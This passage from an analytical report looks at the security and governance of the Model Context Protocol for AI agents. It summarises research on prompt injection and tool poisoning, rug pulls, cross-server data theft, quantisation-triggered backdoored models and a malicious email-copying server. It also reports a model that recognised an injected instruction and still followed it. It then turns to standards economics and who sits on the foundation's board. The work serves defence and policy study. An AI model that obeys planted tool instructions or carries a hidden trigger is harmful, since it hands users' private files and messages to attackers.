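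A safe format also doesn't show how the model will behave. A safetensors file can hold a model that helps with fraud, or one that writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and it will load without a warning. *Mind the Gap* (2025) showed that an attacker can train a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it to GGUF. A safety test of the original release could miss this, so testers should also check the quantised copies that people run.

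## Which risks come from the protocol and not from the model?

Suppose an agent reads a meeting invitation from a stranger and then deletes every event in the user's calendar. The invitation contains a prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent treats it as an instruction. The model follows the instruction, but the app also allows the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it, which MCP permits. A better model, a better app or a stricter specification could each have prevented the deletion.

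To find out how much each part contributes, researchers can change one part and keep the rest the same. This gives a rough way to divide risks by source:

| Source of risk | How to recognise it | Example | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Every program that follows the rules is exposed | A server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it | The standard's maintainers |
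| Implementation | Another program that follows the same rules isn't exposed | A server runs text from a request as a command | That program's developer |
| Model | The problem grows or shrinks when only the model changes | A model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page | The model's developer |
| Scale | One flaw appears in many systems at once | A mistake in a toolkit ends up in every server built with it | The toolkit's maintainers, and everyone who has to update |

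The categories overlap. MCP leaves so much optional that a careful developer can often close a gap in the specification. Pickle files are a clearer case of specification risk, because the format itself lets a file run code. Scale determines how much harm a flaw can do, but it isn't a flaw itself.

### What each attack exploits

Attacks on MCP abuse different kinds of trust. Tool poisoning abuses trust in tool descriptions, where the developer of a malicious server can hide instructions to the model. The user may see only a tool that adds numbers, while the model reads a request to send a private file along with the numbers. If the host puts every description in the model's input, one server's text can change how the model uses another server's tools, even if the user never uses the malicious tool.

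Other attacks exploit trust in a tool's results. The calendar server in the example above worked as intended and passed on text written by a stranger, so vetting the server wouldn't have helped.

When an agent connects to several servers, a malicious one can use the agent's access to the others. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a malicious server and a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, but its tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's messages.

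That demonstration also included a rug pull, which abuses an approval the user has already given. The server showed a harmless description at installation and later switched to a malicious one. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without anyone having to approve the change.

An attacker can impersonate a popular server by publishing one whose name differs by a single letter, and many people will install it without checking. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from GitHub without verifying it.

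Some attacks work without a malicious server because the agent has too much access. If a user lets an agent read private code and write to public projects, an attacker can trick the agent into publishing the private code. The NSA cites GitHub's MCP server as an example.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by which part of the system could stop them earliest. It finds that existing defences mostly protect tools, while hosts, network connections and the sites that distribute servers have much less protection. The host is an especially useful place for a check because it has both the model's request and the details of the action about to happen.

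### Do attacks work better through MCP?

To isolate the protocol's effect, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on agents that used MCP and compared them with agents that called equivalent functions directly. They used five MCP servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
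| Instructions planted in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Altered tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attacks that spread across servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Malicious requests to the host's model (Sampling) | Not possible | 67.2% | |
| Overall, as reported | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the increase as 23% to 41%, which doesn't match their table. The smallest difference in the table is 16.6 points, and the relative increases run from 53% to 211%. The overall figure for direct calls is the plain average of its rows, but the overall MCP figure of 52.8% isn't. The three comparable MCP rows average 53.7%, and all four average 57.1%. A weighted average could explain the 52.8%, but the paper gives no weights.

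It's also unclear why MCP would make the model easier to fool, since the model never handles MCP messages. The experiment kept the tools, the malicious text and the prompting strategy the same, so something else about the model's input must have differed. The paper doesn't identify what it was. An app that calls functions directly can mix their results in one input, as an MCP host does.

An earlier comparison, *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025), found partly the opposite. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with direct function calling and 62.59% with MCP. Only the attacks aimed at the model succeeded more often with MCP, at 68.28% compared with 59%. Whether MCP looks safer therefore depends on which attacks the researchers include.

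Both studies are now mostly of historical interest. Maloyan and Namiot analysed the first version of the specification, and Sampling, which produced their highest success rate, is now on its way out. Their tests of isolation are more useful today because agents still combine data from several servers:

| Rule for moving data between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
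| Ask the user each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict isolation stopped most attacks but also blocked about a third of the useful work. People often want an agent because it can read a file with one tool and update a database with another. Any way of connecting those tools would create some of this risk, and MCP makes connecting them easy. Asking the user looks like a good compromise if users read each request carefully, as the researchers assumed, but frequent requests make that unlikely.

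### Seven apps, one standard

Apps that support MCP differ widely in how exposed they are to attack, which suggests that the specification does not determine most of the risk. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven apps in November 2025. The attacks were meant to read private files, record the user's activity, create a misleading link and run code from the internet. All four worked in Cursor, a code editor, and none fully worked in Claude Desktop.

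This range makes the apps look more different than they were. There were only four attacks, so each one counts for 25 percentage points. The 0% for Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code leaves out one partial failure each. Langflow partly failed three tests, and Cline failed one outright. Cursor was the only app that failed all four.

The apps also didn't all use the same model. Most ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor used several models by default, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Many attacks failed because the model refused to cooperate. Five of the seven apps didn't check tool descriptions at all. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test only because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers couldn't create clickable links.

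There is still some evidence that the app matters. Claude Desktop and Continue blocked the attempt to read private files, while Claude Code, with the same model, blocked it only partly. The interface can matter too. Claude Desktop's approval screen included everything the agent was about to send, but users had to scroll sideways to read it all, so they could easily approve a call without noticing the stolen data in it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of app matters more than the choice of model, but their test was too small and too uneven to support that.

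### What newer models can and can't fix

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) came to the opposite conclusion after a much larger test, reported in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. In July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models with 12 frameworks, most of them software libraries for building agents. The tests used working tools and a server set up to receive stolen data. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall. By model, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%.

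An attack usually counted as successful if the agent made a call the attacker wanted. A secret reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of successful attacks, partly because many of the malicious tools were dummies that sent nothing.

The other three frameworks differed mostly by accident. Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name and lowered its attack success rate to 16.6%. AG2's code rarely completed the outgoing call, so attacks on it succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Attacks on smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, succeeded 34.4% of the time. None of the frameworks deliberately checks tool descriptions for attacks. For some models, frameworks differed more than the averages show. With Llama 4 Maverick, success rates varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks.

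*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But frameworks aren't finished apps, and a company that builds on one can add approval screens and limit which files the agent may open. Shaikh and Montaruli show that the frameworks add little protection today, but this doesn't rule out protection from software around a model.

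The evidence is mixed on whether better models reduce the risk. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models carried out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases, and GPT-4o did so almost every time. The researchers' explanation was that a model trained to follow complicated instructions will also follow malicious ones. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, the corresponding rate was below 2% for each of the three newest Claude models and 14.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was higher for Mistral Large 3 (43.7%) than for Mistral Large 2 (21.6%).

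Even the low rates may understate the risk. The scenarios drew on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed the instructions in it.

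Some attacks don't go through the model. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 kinds of attack on nine models and kept everything else in the agent the same. Average success ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. These rates aren't comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5% failure rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, because the two studies used such different attacks. One attack in *COPEX* redirected the client's network connection, and it worked with every model because nothing in the model's input revealed it. Scanning the user's request and the tools' text for malicious content cut success by 48.8% across a set of eight attacks, but did nothing against attacks that bypassed that text.

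*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a similar split in WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Two attacks that abused the way pages register tools succeeded every time with older models, and 94% and 100% of the time with newer ones. The success rate of an attack that relied on the wording of a tool's description fell from 35% to 17%. Upgrading the model barely affected the registration attacks, which is some of the best evidence that protocol risks are separate from model risks.

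### A server that copied its users' email

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, an impostor was offering an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered this, reports that the impostor had copied the code from Postmark's own project on GitHub. Postmark hadn't published its server on npm, so the name was available. The impostor's server worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a line that secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of software flaws, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious.

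ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the impostor went through fifteen versions and turned malicious within two days, whereas Koi writes of a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

Nobody knows how many emails the attacker obtained. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 a day assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total, which may overstate the number of users.

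The model worked correctly in this case. It called the server to send an email, and the server sent it and returned a success message. A more careful model would not have detected a problem, and stricter logins wouldn't have helped, because the users meant to give the server access to their email.

An attacker could have put the same line in an ordinary email library unrelated to AI. MCP contributed by making it easy to plug a stranger's code into many people's agents, without requiring a new check when that code changed. The impostor later deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

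The Postmark case was an early one, and the NSA's May 2026 guidance lists more problems. For example, some open-source agents let attackers run commands on a server by putting them in a tool's inputs. But the list mixes real attacks with researchers' demonstrations and gives no victim counts, so it's better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### One flaw in many systems

Estimates of how many MCP servers have flaws vary widely. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 222 open-source servers and found at least one weakness in 191 (86.0%). Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,899 servers that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted, since automated scanners can flag code that no attacker could exploit.

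Neither number shows that MCP servers are worse than the custom connectors they replace. Companies usually keep custom connectors private, so outside researchers can't scan them, and nobody knows how many flaws they contain.

In the earlier example of 10 applications and 200 tools, suppose 5% of connectors have a serious flaw, whether custom or shared. Of the 2,000 custom connectors, 100 would have a flaw, and each would expose one application. Of the 200 shared servers, 10 would have a flaw, and each would expose ten applications. Either way, 100 connections are exposed. But an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared server can use it against ten applications, and a developer who fixes it can protect all ten.

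Bucknall and colleagues describe a weakness in how MCP's official toolkits launch local servers, which every server built on those toolkits inherits. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers can also reuse a malicious prompt or server configuration, because one that works against one MCP product may work against many others.

Defenders benefit from this uniformity too. When researchers found that MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, could let an attacker run code on a developer's computer, one new version fixed it for everyone who updated. Kumar and colleagues call servers a natural choke point for prevention. Because all calls have the same form, a company can also send them through a single gateway that records them, but the NSA finds that many implementations log little or nothing.

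A common format also makes it easier to inspect tools before an agent uses them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed attacks in other languages and those hidden in a tool's results, so it would be only a partial defence, but the same scanner can check any MCP server, whereas custom connectors might each need their own scanner.

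So far, no one has agreed to be responsible for that check. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. MCP's toolkit project replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most popular of the frameworks, said its library is meant to pass on information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave the checking to whoever builds the final app, who may well assume that the framework has already done it.

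## Why does one standard win, and what do earlier contests show?

People choose a standard partly for how many others use it, so a standard can win without being the best design, or a particularly secure one. Economists worked out the consequences in the 1980s, with telephones, typewriters and computers in mind.

### A worked example

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct from indirect network effects. Telephones have direct effects because each one becomes more useful as more people have them. Indirect effects work through other products. A popular computer, for example, attracts more software, which makes it more appealing to the next buyer. MCP's network effects are mostly indirect. A Claude user gains nothing directly when a stranger starts using Cursor, but each new MCP host gives developers another reason to write servers,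 which the Claude user can also use.

Suppose a user's benefit from a standard is its stand-alone value plus 0.1 for each existing user. Standard A is worth 5 on its own and has 100 users. Standard B has a better design, worth 7 on its own, but only 10 users. A newcomer gets 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 from A and 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 8 from B, so they choose A. B's better design adds as much value as 20 users, so the newcomer would prefer B only if A led by fewer than 20 users.

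The result can change without any change to the two designs:

| Situation | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer counts only existing users | 15 | 8 |
| The newcomer expects the next 100 people to choose A | 25 | 8 |
| The newcomer expects the next 100 people to choose B | 15 | 18 |
| A converter passes on 80% of the benefit of the other standard's users | 15.8 | 16 |
| The two standards work together fully | 16 | 18 |

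The second and third rows show why expectations matter. If everyone expects one standard to win, whether A or B, everyone joins it and the expectation comes true. Katz and Shapiro found that several outcomes can be stable, even with the same products and customers. This gives companies a reason to publish long lists of supporters before many people use a standard.

A good converter can help a standard with few users win. In the example, though, a converter that passed on only 75% of the benefit would leave A slightly ahead. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks tend to favour it. A's owner, for example, would lose its advantage if B's users could reach everyone on A.

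Switching costs affect people who have already chosen. Each A user now gets about 15, and would get about 18 if all of them moved to B together. If switching costs 1 per person, everyone would gain from the move, but the first person to go alone would get only 7. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) calls this reluctance to move "excess inertia". It arises because early movers bear more than their share of the cost of incompatibility. The opposite can also happen, when newcomers rush to a new standard without considering the people they leave behind on the old one.

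In the example, the thousandth user adds as much value as the tenth. Katz and Shapiro assume instead that each extra user adds less than the one before, which seems more realistic for agents' tools. The fiftieth calendar server adds very little compared with the first, so a standard with 2,000 good servers may be nearly as attractive as one with 20,000.

### How chance can pick the winner

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed that the winner can depend on the order in which people arrive. In a version with the numbers above, half of the newcomers value A at 7 and B at 5 before counting other users, and the other half value them the other way around. They arrive in random order, and everyone still gains 0.1 per existing user.

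At first, people choose their favourite, so A's lead rises and falls like the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. Once A leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer B's design choose A, so its lead can only grow. On average, one standard gets that far ahead after a little over 400 arrivals. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one standard would win, but not which.

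Arthur's model leaves out foresight and ownership, which both matter in real contests. If someone owned B, they could pay newcomers to join, and in the first example a little over 7 each would be enough. Margolis and Stan Liebowitz argue that ownership and contracts can solve many supposed network problems like this.

### Is the QWERTY keyboard a mistake?

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave lock-in its most famous example. Christopher Sholes, who developed an early typewriter, rearranged its keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington took over the design in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and several rival typewriters had other layouts.

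Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers built it around Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because changing the keys on a new typewriter was much cheaper than retraining a typist. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

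David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His evidence included a 1940s US Navy experiment with the Dvorak keyboard, a layout patented in the 1930s. The Navy reported that faster typing paid for the retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak keyboard. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their argument published in Reason, they describe searching several national libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy with a group that promoted Dvorak's design. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the Navy experiment.

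The Navy study compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak with 18 who got more practice on QWERTY. It measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test score to the last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half.

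A more careful test for the US government in the 1950s gave the opposite result. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who received extra training. The test was small, though, and its purpose was to decide whether to retrain people who already knew QWERTY. It is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies on that question, which found differences of only a few per cent between the layouts.

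QWERTY also suited its first machines very well. On an early Remington, typebars were most likely to jam when a typist used two neighbouring ones in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often this would happen in the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*. It would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak and once every 14 with an alphabetical layout.

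That advantage disappeared long ago because computers have no typebars, but the layout stayed. QWERTY shows that a standard can outlast the reason for its design, but it doesn't show that people are stuck with a much worse one. Keeping an existing standard can also be sensible. If switching in the first example subtracted 5 instead of 1, A's users would end up with 13 after moving together, less than the 15 they already had.

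Farrell and Simcoe (2011) explain in *Four Paths to Compatibility* why the wider dispute is hard to settle. Researchers would need cases in which one standard was clearly better but its rival got an early lead by chance, and such cases are rare.

### VHS and Betamax

*The art of standards wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) discusses three tactics for companies in standards contests: building alliances, moving first and managing expectations. Home video is an example of a contest in which building alliances beat moving first.

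Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in Japan in 1975, and JVC followed with VHS in 1976. The first Betamax machines may have had a slightly sharper picture, but their tapes lasted one hour and VHS tapes lasted two, so a VHS owner could record a whole film without changing the tape. The longer recording time counts against the popular account, which IIASA repeats, that VHS won even though Betamax was technically better.

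Sony doubled Betamax's recording time in 1977 by running the tape more slowly, which sacrificed some picture quality. By then, RCA was selling VHS machines in the United States that could record for four hours. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that many buyers considered VHS the better product, and it was better for recording television while away from home.

JVC also licensed VHS to many other manufacturers, including Matsushita, Hitachi and Sharp, and Matsushita built machines for RCA. This put VHS recorders in more shops, under more familiar brands, and increased competition on price. Sony had partners too, although it is sometimes said to have lost because it kept Betamax to itself. Toshiba, Sanyo and Zenith all sold Betamax machines, but JVC's alliance was larger.

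Films on tape were the most important complementary product. A rental shop with limited shelf space had good reason to stock the format most of its customers owned, and customers had good reason to buy the format the shop stocked. But VHS was already outselling Betamax in 1978, before film rental became a mass market, so rental shops mostly widened a lead VHS already had. Sony began selling VHS recorders itself in 1988.

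Betamax's head start didn't save it because so few homes had a video recorder when VHS arrived in 1976. In terms of the worked example, buyers still valued that lead less than two hours of recording time.

### TCP/IP and OSI

TCP/IP is the pair of protocols that carries data across the internet. Its main rival in the 1980s was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards from ISO and the international body for telephone and telegraph services. OSI had much stronger official support. Bucknall and colleagues list the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC among its backers. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), the governments of almost every country actively opposed adopting the internet, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology.

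TCP/IP's developers had working software early. The IETF expected proposals to come with working code, and engineers revised the specifications as they found problems in use. OSI's committees tried to write complete standards before anyone had built them. They also had to reconcile the wishes of many countries and companies, which made the standards very complicated. As a result, it was hard to build OSI products that worked with one another.

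TCP/IP's other big advantage was that it already had users. It became the only protocol on ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, on 1 January 1983. By 1987, two networks with funding from the US National Science Foundation were also using it. Noel Chiappa (2013), an internet engineer who lived through the contest, called the history in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* fairly accurate but thought it paid too much attention to committees. He considered the head start in users "a Big Deal", because people join a network to communicate with others on it. By the early 1990s, even many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating by email over TCP/IP.

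Government mandates didn't overcome this. *Protocol Wars* reports that several European governments and the US Department of Commerce required compliance with OSI, and that the US Department of Defense planned to move to it. A government can make its offices buy OSI products, but an office gains little from a network its contacts don't use. After the World Wide Web began to spread rapidly in 1993, replacing TCP/IP became practically impossible, and the mandates faded.

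The Department of Defense paid for TCP/IP's development, made it the standard for military networks and switched off the older protocol on ARPANET. This was also a government mandate, and it worked, so TCP/IP's success doesn't show that the market beat the government. The department had a replacement that already ran, which the OSI mandates lacked, and it controlled the network it was changing, which the governments behind OSI mostly did not.

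The outcome was also less certain than it looks now. Dave Crocker (2013), who was on the IETF's steering group in 1992, thinks an OSI protocol called CLNP had a reasonable chance of being chosen that year in the search for a new version of the Internet Protocol. A separate board endorsed it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates, which brought long-standing resentment of the board to a crisis. One part of OSI, the X.509 format for digital certificates, still helps to secure the internet.

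### How MCP won

Anthropic's release of MCP in November 2024 resembled TCP/IP's early days more than OSI's. The specification came with Python and TypeScript toolkits, support in the Claude desktop app, and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, so a developer could have a working connection the same afternoon.

MCP also didn't require services to replace what they already had, because a server can sit on top of an existing web API. *Standards wars* (Varian, 1998) distinguishes evolution, which keeps compatibility, from revolution, which breaks it. MCP was an evolution, so a company could try it at little risk.

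OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google followed in April, the same month it released A2A. By December, according to the Model Context Protocol project, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code could all use MCP servers. That month Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were among the AAIF's supporters.

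MCP spread remarkably fast, though not as fast as Bucknall and colleagues' comparison with the early internet suggests. They note that the internet took about two decades to reach as many host computers as MCP had potential servers after 15 months. But they use Stein's unfiltered count of more than 70,000 candidates, of which 19,388 remained after filtering. Publishing a small program also takes much less effort than connecting a computer to a network did in 1980.

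MCP also faced less opposition than VHS or TCP/IP did. In November 2024, the usual alternative was a custom connector, and no other shared tool protocol had many users. Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways to reach compatibility: a standards war, negotiation, following a leader, and using converters or several standards at once. MCP's success looks most like following a leader, although Anthropic was an unusual leader because ChatGPT had far more users than Claude.

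OpenAI's decision probably persuaded many developers that MCP would last, though better models were also driving interest in agents at the time.

### Why did rivals accept a competitor's protocol?

OpenAI's choice seems odd at first, because a company with ChatGPT's audience might have been expected to promote its own tool format. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to resist compatibility. Farrell and Klemperer, surveying later research, conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatibility too often.

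The network that mattered was the stock of tools, rather than the number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI had retired its plug-ins in 2024, so it probably had less to protect than ChatGPT's popularity suggests. By March 2025, developers had written thousands of tools for MCP. Supporting MCP let ChatGPT use those tools. With a rival format, OpenAI would have had to ask developers to rebuild them.

These companies also make their money from models and the apps built on them. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms like to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and keep competing where they have an advantage. A calendar server makes both GPT and Claude more useful. Anthropic charged nothing for MCP and published the code, so rivals could use it without paying a competitor and make their own version if Anthropic changed course.

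Supporting MCP also took little engineering work, because OpenAI didn't have to change its models or drop function calling. If MCP had failed, OpenAI would have wasted only that work.

OpenAI and Google adopted MCP eight or nine months before it moved to a foundation, so the move can't explain why they adopted it, though it may explain why they stayed. The more products a company builds on a competitor's protocol, the more that competitor's future decisions could hurt it, and shared ownership reduces that risk.

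The companies that agreed on MCP have backed different payment protocols. OpenAI and Stripe support one, and Google supports another. A company that handles the checkout can earn a fee on each sale and influence which sellers customers see. Farrell and Simcoe's analysis suggests that companies will fight harder over a standard when the winner gains more from having its own design chosen. The AI companies seem to have cooperated on tools partly because winning would have gained them so little.

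### What could displace MCP?

MCP's lead is less secure than TCP/IP's was, because a host can support several standards at once. An agent can call an MCP server for one job and use the command line for the next. Command-line agents already do as well as or better than agents using MCP on many tasks, so MCP could become less used even if no rival protocol replaces it. Coding agents could also write connectors when they need them, which would make MCP's large library of existing servers less valuable.

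A direct replacement would probably come with a converter that could automatically translate most existing servers' tool lists into the new format. In the worked example, a converter that preserved 80% of the benefit was enough to let the better design win. Translating tools between formats should usually preserve more than that.

MCP's own changes can also make it easier for a rival standard to win developers. The July 2026 version removed sessions, and some server developers had to rewrite code. Developers who have to rewrite a server anyway have less reason to stay with MCP. The new policy of giving twelve months' notice before removing a feature reduces this risk, but it also means keeping old features for longer.

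The standard could also split while keeping its name. Extensions are optional, and a popular app could support some that others don't. If most developers wrote servers that relied on extensions only ChatGPT supported, for example, those servers might work poorly elsewhere. In practice, the standard would be whatever ChatGPT supported, and OpenAI would have the kind of network that companies tend to protect.

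Typists' training kept QWERTY in place. MCP has no close equivalent, because a host could switch to another protocol without retraining its model. Companies would find it harder to move the arrangements they have built around MCP, such as logins, security reviews, gateways and lists of approved servers. For example, a converter can translate a tool's description in a second, but a hospital's security team would still have to approve the new connection.

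## Who decides what the standards say?

MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call. Eight people, MCP's two lead maintainers and six core maintainers, have the power to make this a requirement by changing "SHOULD" to "MUST". Hosts could ignore the change, but most companies want their products to work with everyone else's. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues argue that whoever defines a popular specification has significant power without any formal authority.

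### Kinds of standards body

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Why people follow its standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC | National standards organisations, one per country | Countries vote on drafts | Laws, contracts and trade rules refer to them |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, plus companies that pay to take part | Consensus, with governments having the final say | It is a United Nations agency |
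| IETF | Any individual | Rough consensus | Its protocols already run the internet |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Organisations that pay a fee, and invited experts | Consensus among members | Browser makers build what it specifies |
| Industry consortium, such as the AAIF | Mostly companies that pay a fee | A board votes | Its members' products use them |
| Single company | Employees | The company decides | The company's products are popular |

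ISO and the ITU get some of their authority from governments. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. An ITU standard is voluntary until a country writes it into law.

Governments have given neither the IETF nor the AAIF official status, so the classification that Bucknall and colleagues follow puts them in the same category. But anyone can take part in an IETF working group by signing up to its mailing list, while a company has to pay to get a vote in the AAIF.

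A published standard may also go unused. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. By contrast, most of the large AI companies were using MCP before any standards body was involved.

### Defaults, refusals and deadlines

Standard writers get much of their power from choosing defaults, because busy developers tend to keep them. If MCP's official toolkits prompted for approval before every destructive call by default, many apps would do the same even if their developers had never thought about it.

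A standard's writers can also refuse to add a feature. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported the weakness described earlier in how MCP's toolkits launch local servers. The toolkit runs whatever command it finds in the client's settings, so an attacker who can change the settings can run any program on the computer. One proposed fix was for clients to launch only verified servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in MCP, because MCP treats the settings as trusted and makes the host's developer responsible for protecting them. An update to MCP's security policy then set out the same position.

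There was a case for refusing the fix, because it would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its developer published the right paperwork. But the refusal left thousands of app developers to each protect their users from a problem that the toolkits could have handled once.

The timing of changes matters for similar reasons. When the maintainers removed sessions in July, developers whose servers relied on sessions had to rewrite code on a schedule others had set. A large company with an employee among the maintainers could prepare months ahead.

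### What a seat on the board costs

The AAIF sells membership in tiers. A platinum member pays $350,000 and appoints one person to the governing board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's price list. A gold member pays $200,000 for a share in a single elected seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size, and universities and charities can join free, but neither group has a seat. (All of these prices are higher for organisations that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation.)

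Platinum membership in the AAIF is listed as unavailable. The charter caps it at eight members, and the same eight companies have held the places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many machines. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch and, since this year, safetensors.

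| Seats on the governing board | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | 1 each, with at most 8 members | 1 each | 1 each |
| Gold members | 1 in total | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Silver members | None | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Others | None | 2 chairs of technical bodies and 2 elected programmers | 1 associate member and 1 from the technical council |

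The difference is large in practice. The AAIF named 18 gold members at its launch in 2025, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) listed another 18, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced seven more in October. If all 43 are still members, the PyTorch Foundation's formula would give them 14 seats and the CNCF's three. At list prices, they would pay a total of $8.6 million for one seat, while the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million for eight.

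The technical committee, which reviews projects that want to join, consists of one representative from each platinum member. But anyone can watch its meetings, and members of every tier can take part in the working groups.

For the first three years, a platinum member that contributed a project can also veto changes to the charter, new policies, a higher cap on platinum membership and the admission of new projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. If a rival to MCP applied to join the AAIF before the end of 2028, Anthropic could keep it out. Neither of the other two funds has a cap or a veto like this.

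The CNCF also has protections that the AAIF lacks. Its charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. It has a separate board for companies that use its software but don't sell it. In the case of agents, such a company might be a hospital or a bank. The AAIF has no such board, although JPMorgan Chase and American Express are gold members.

### Who controls MCP itself

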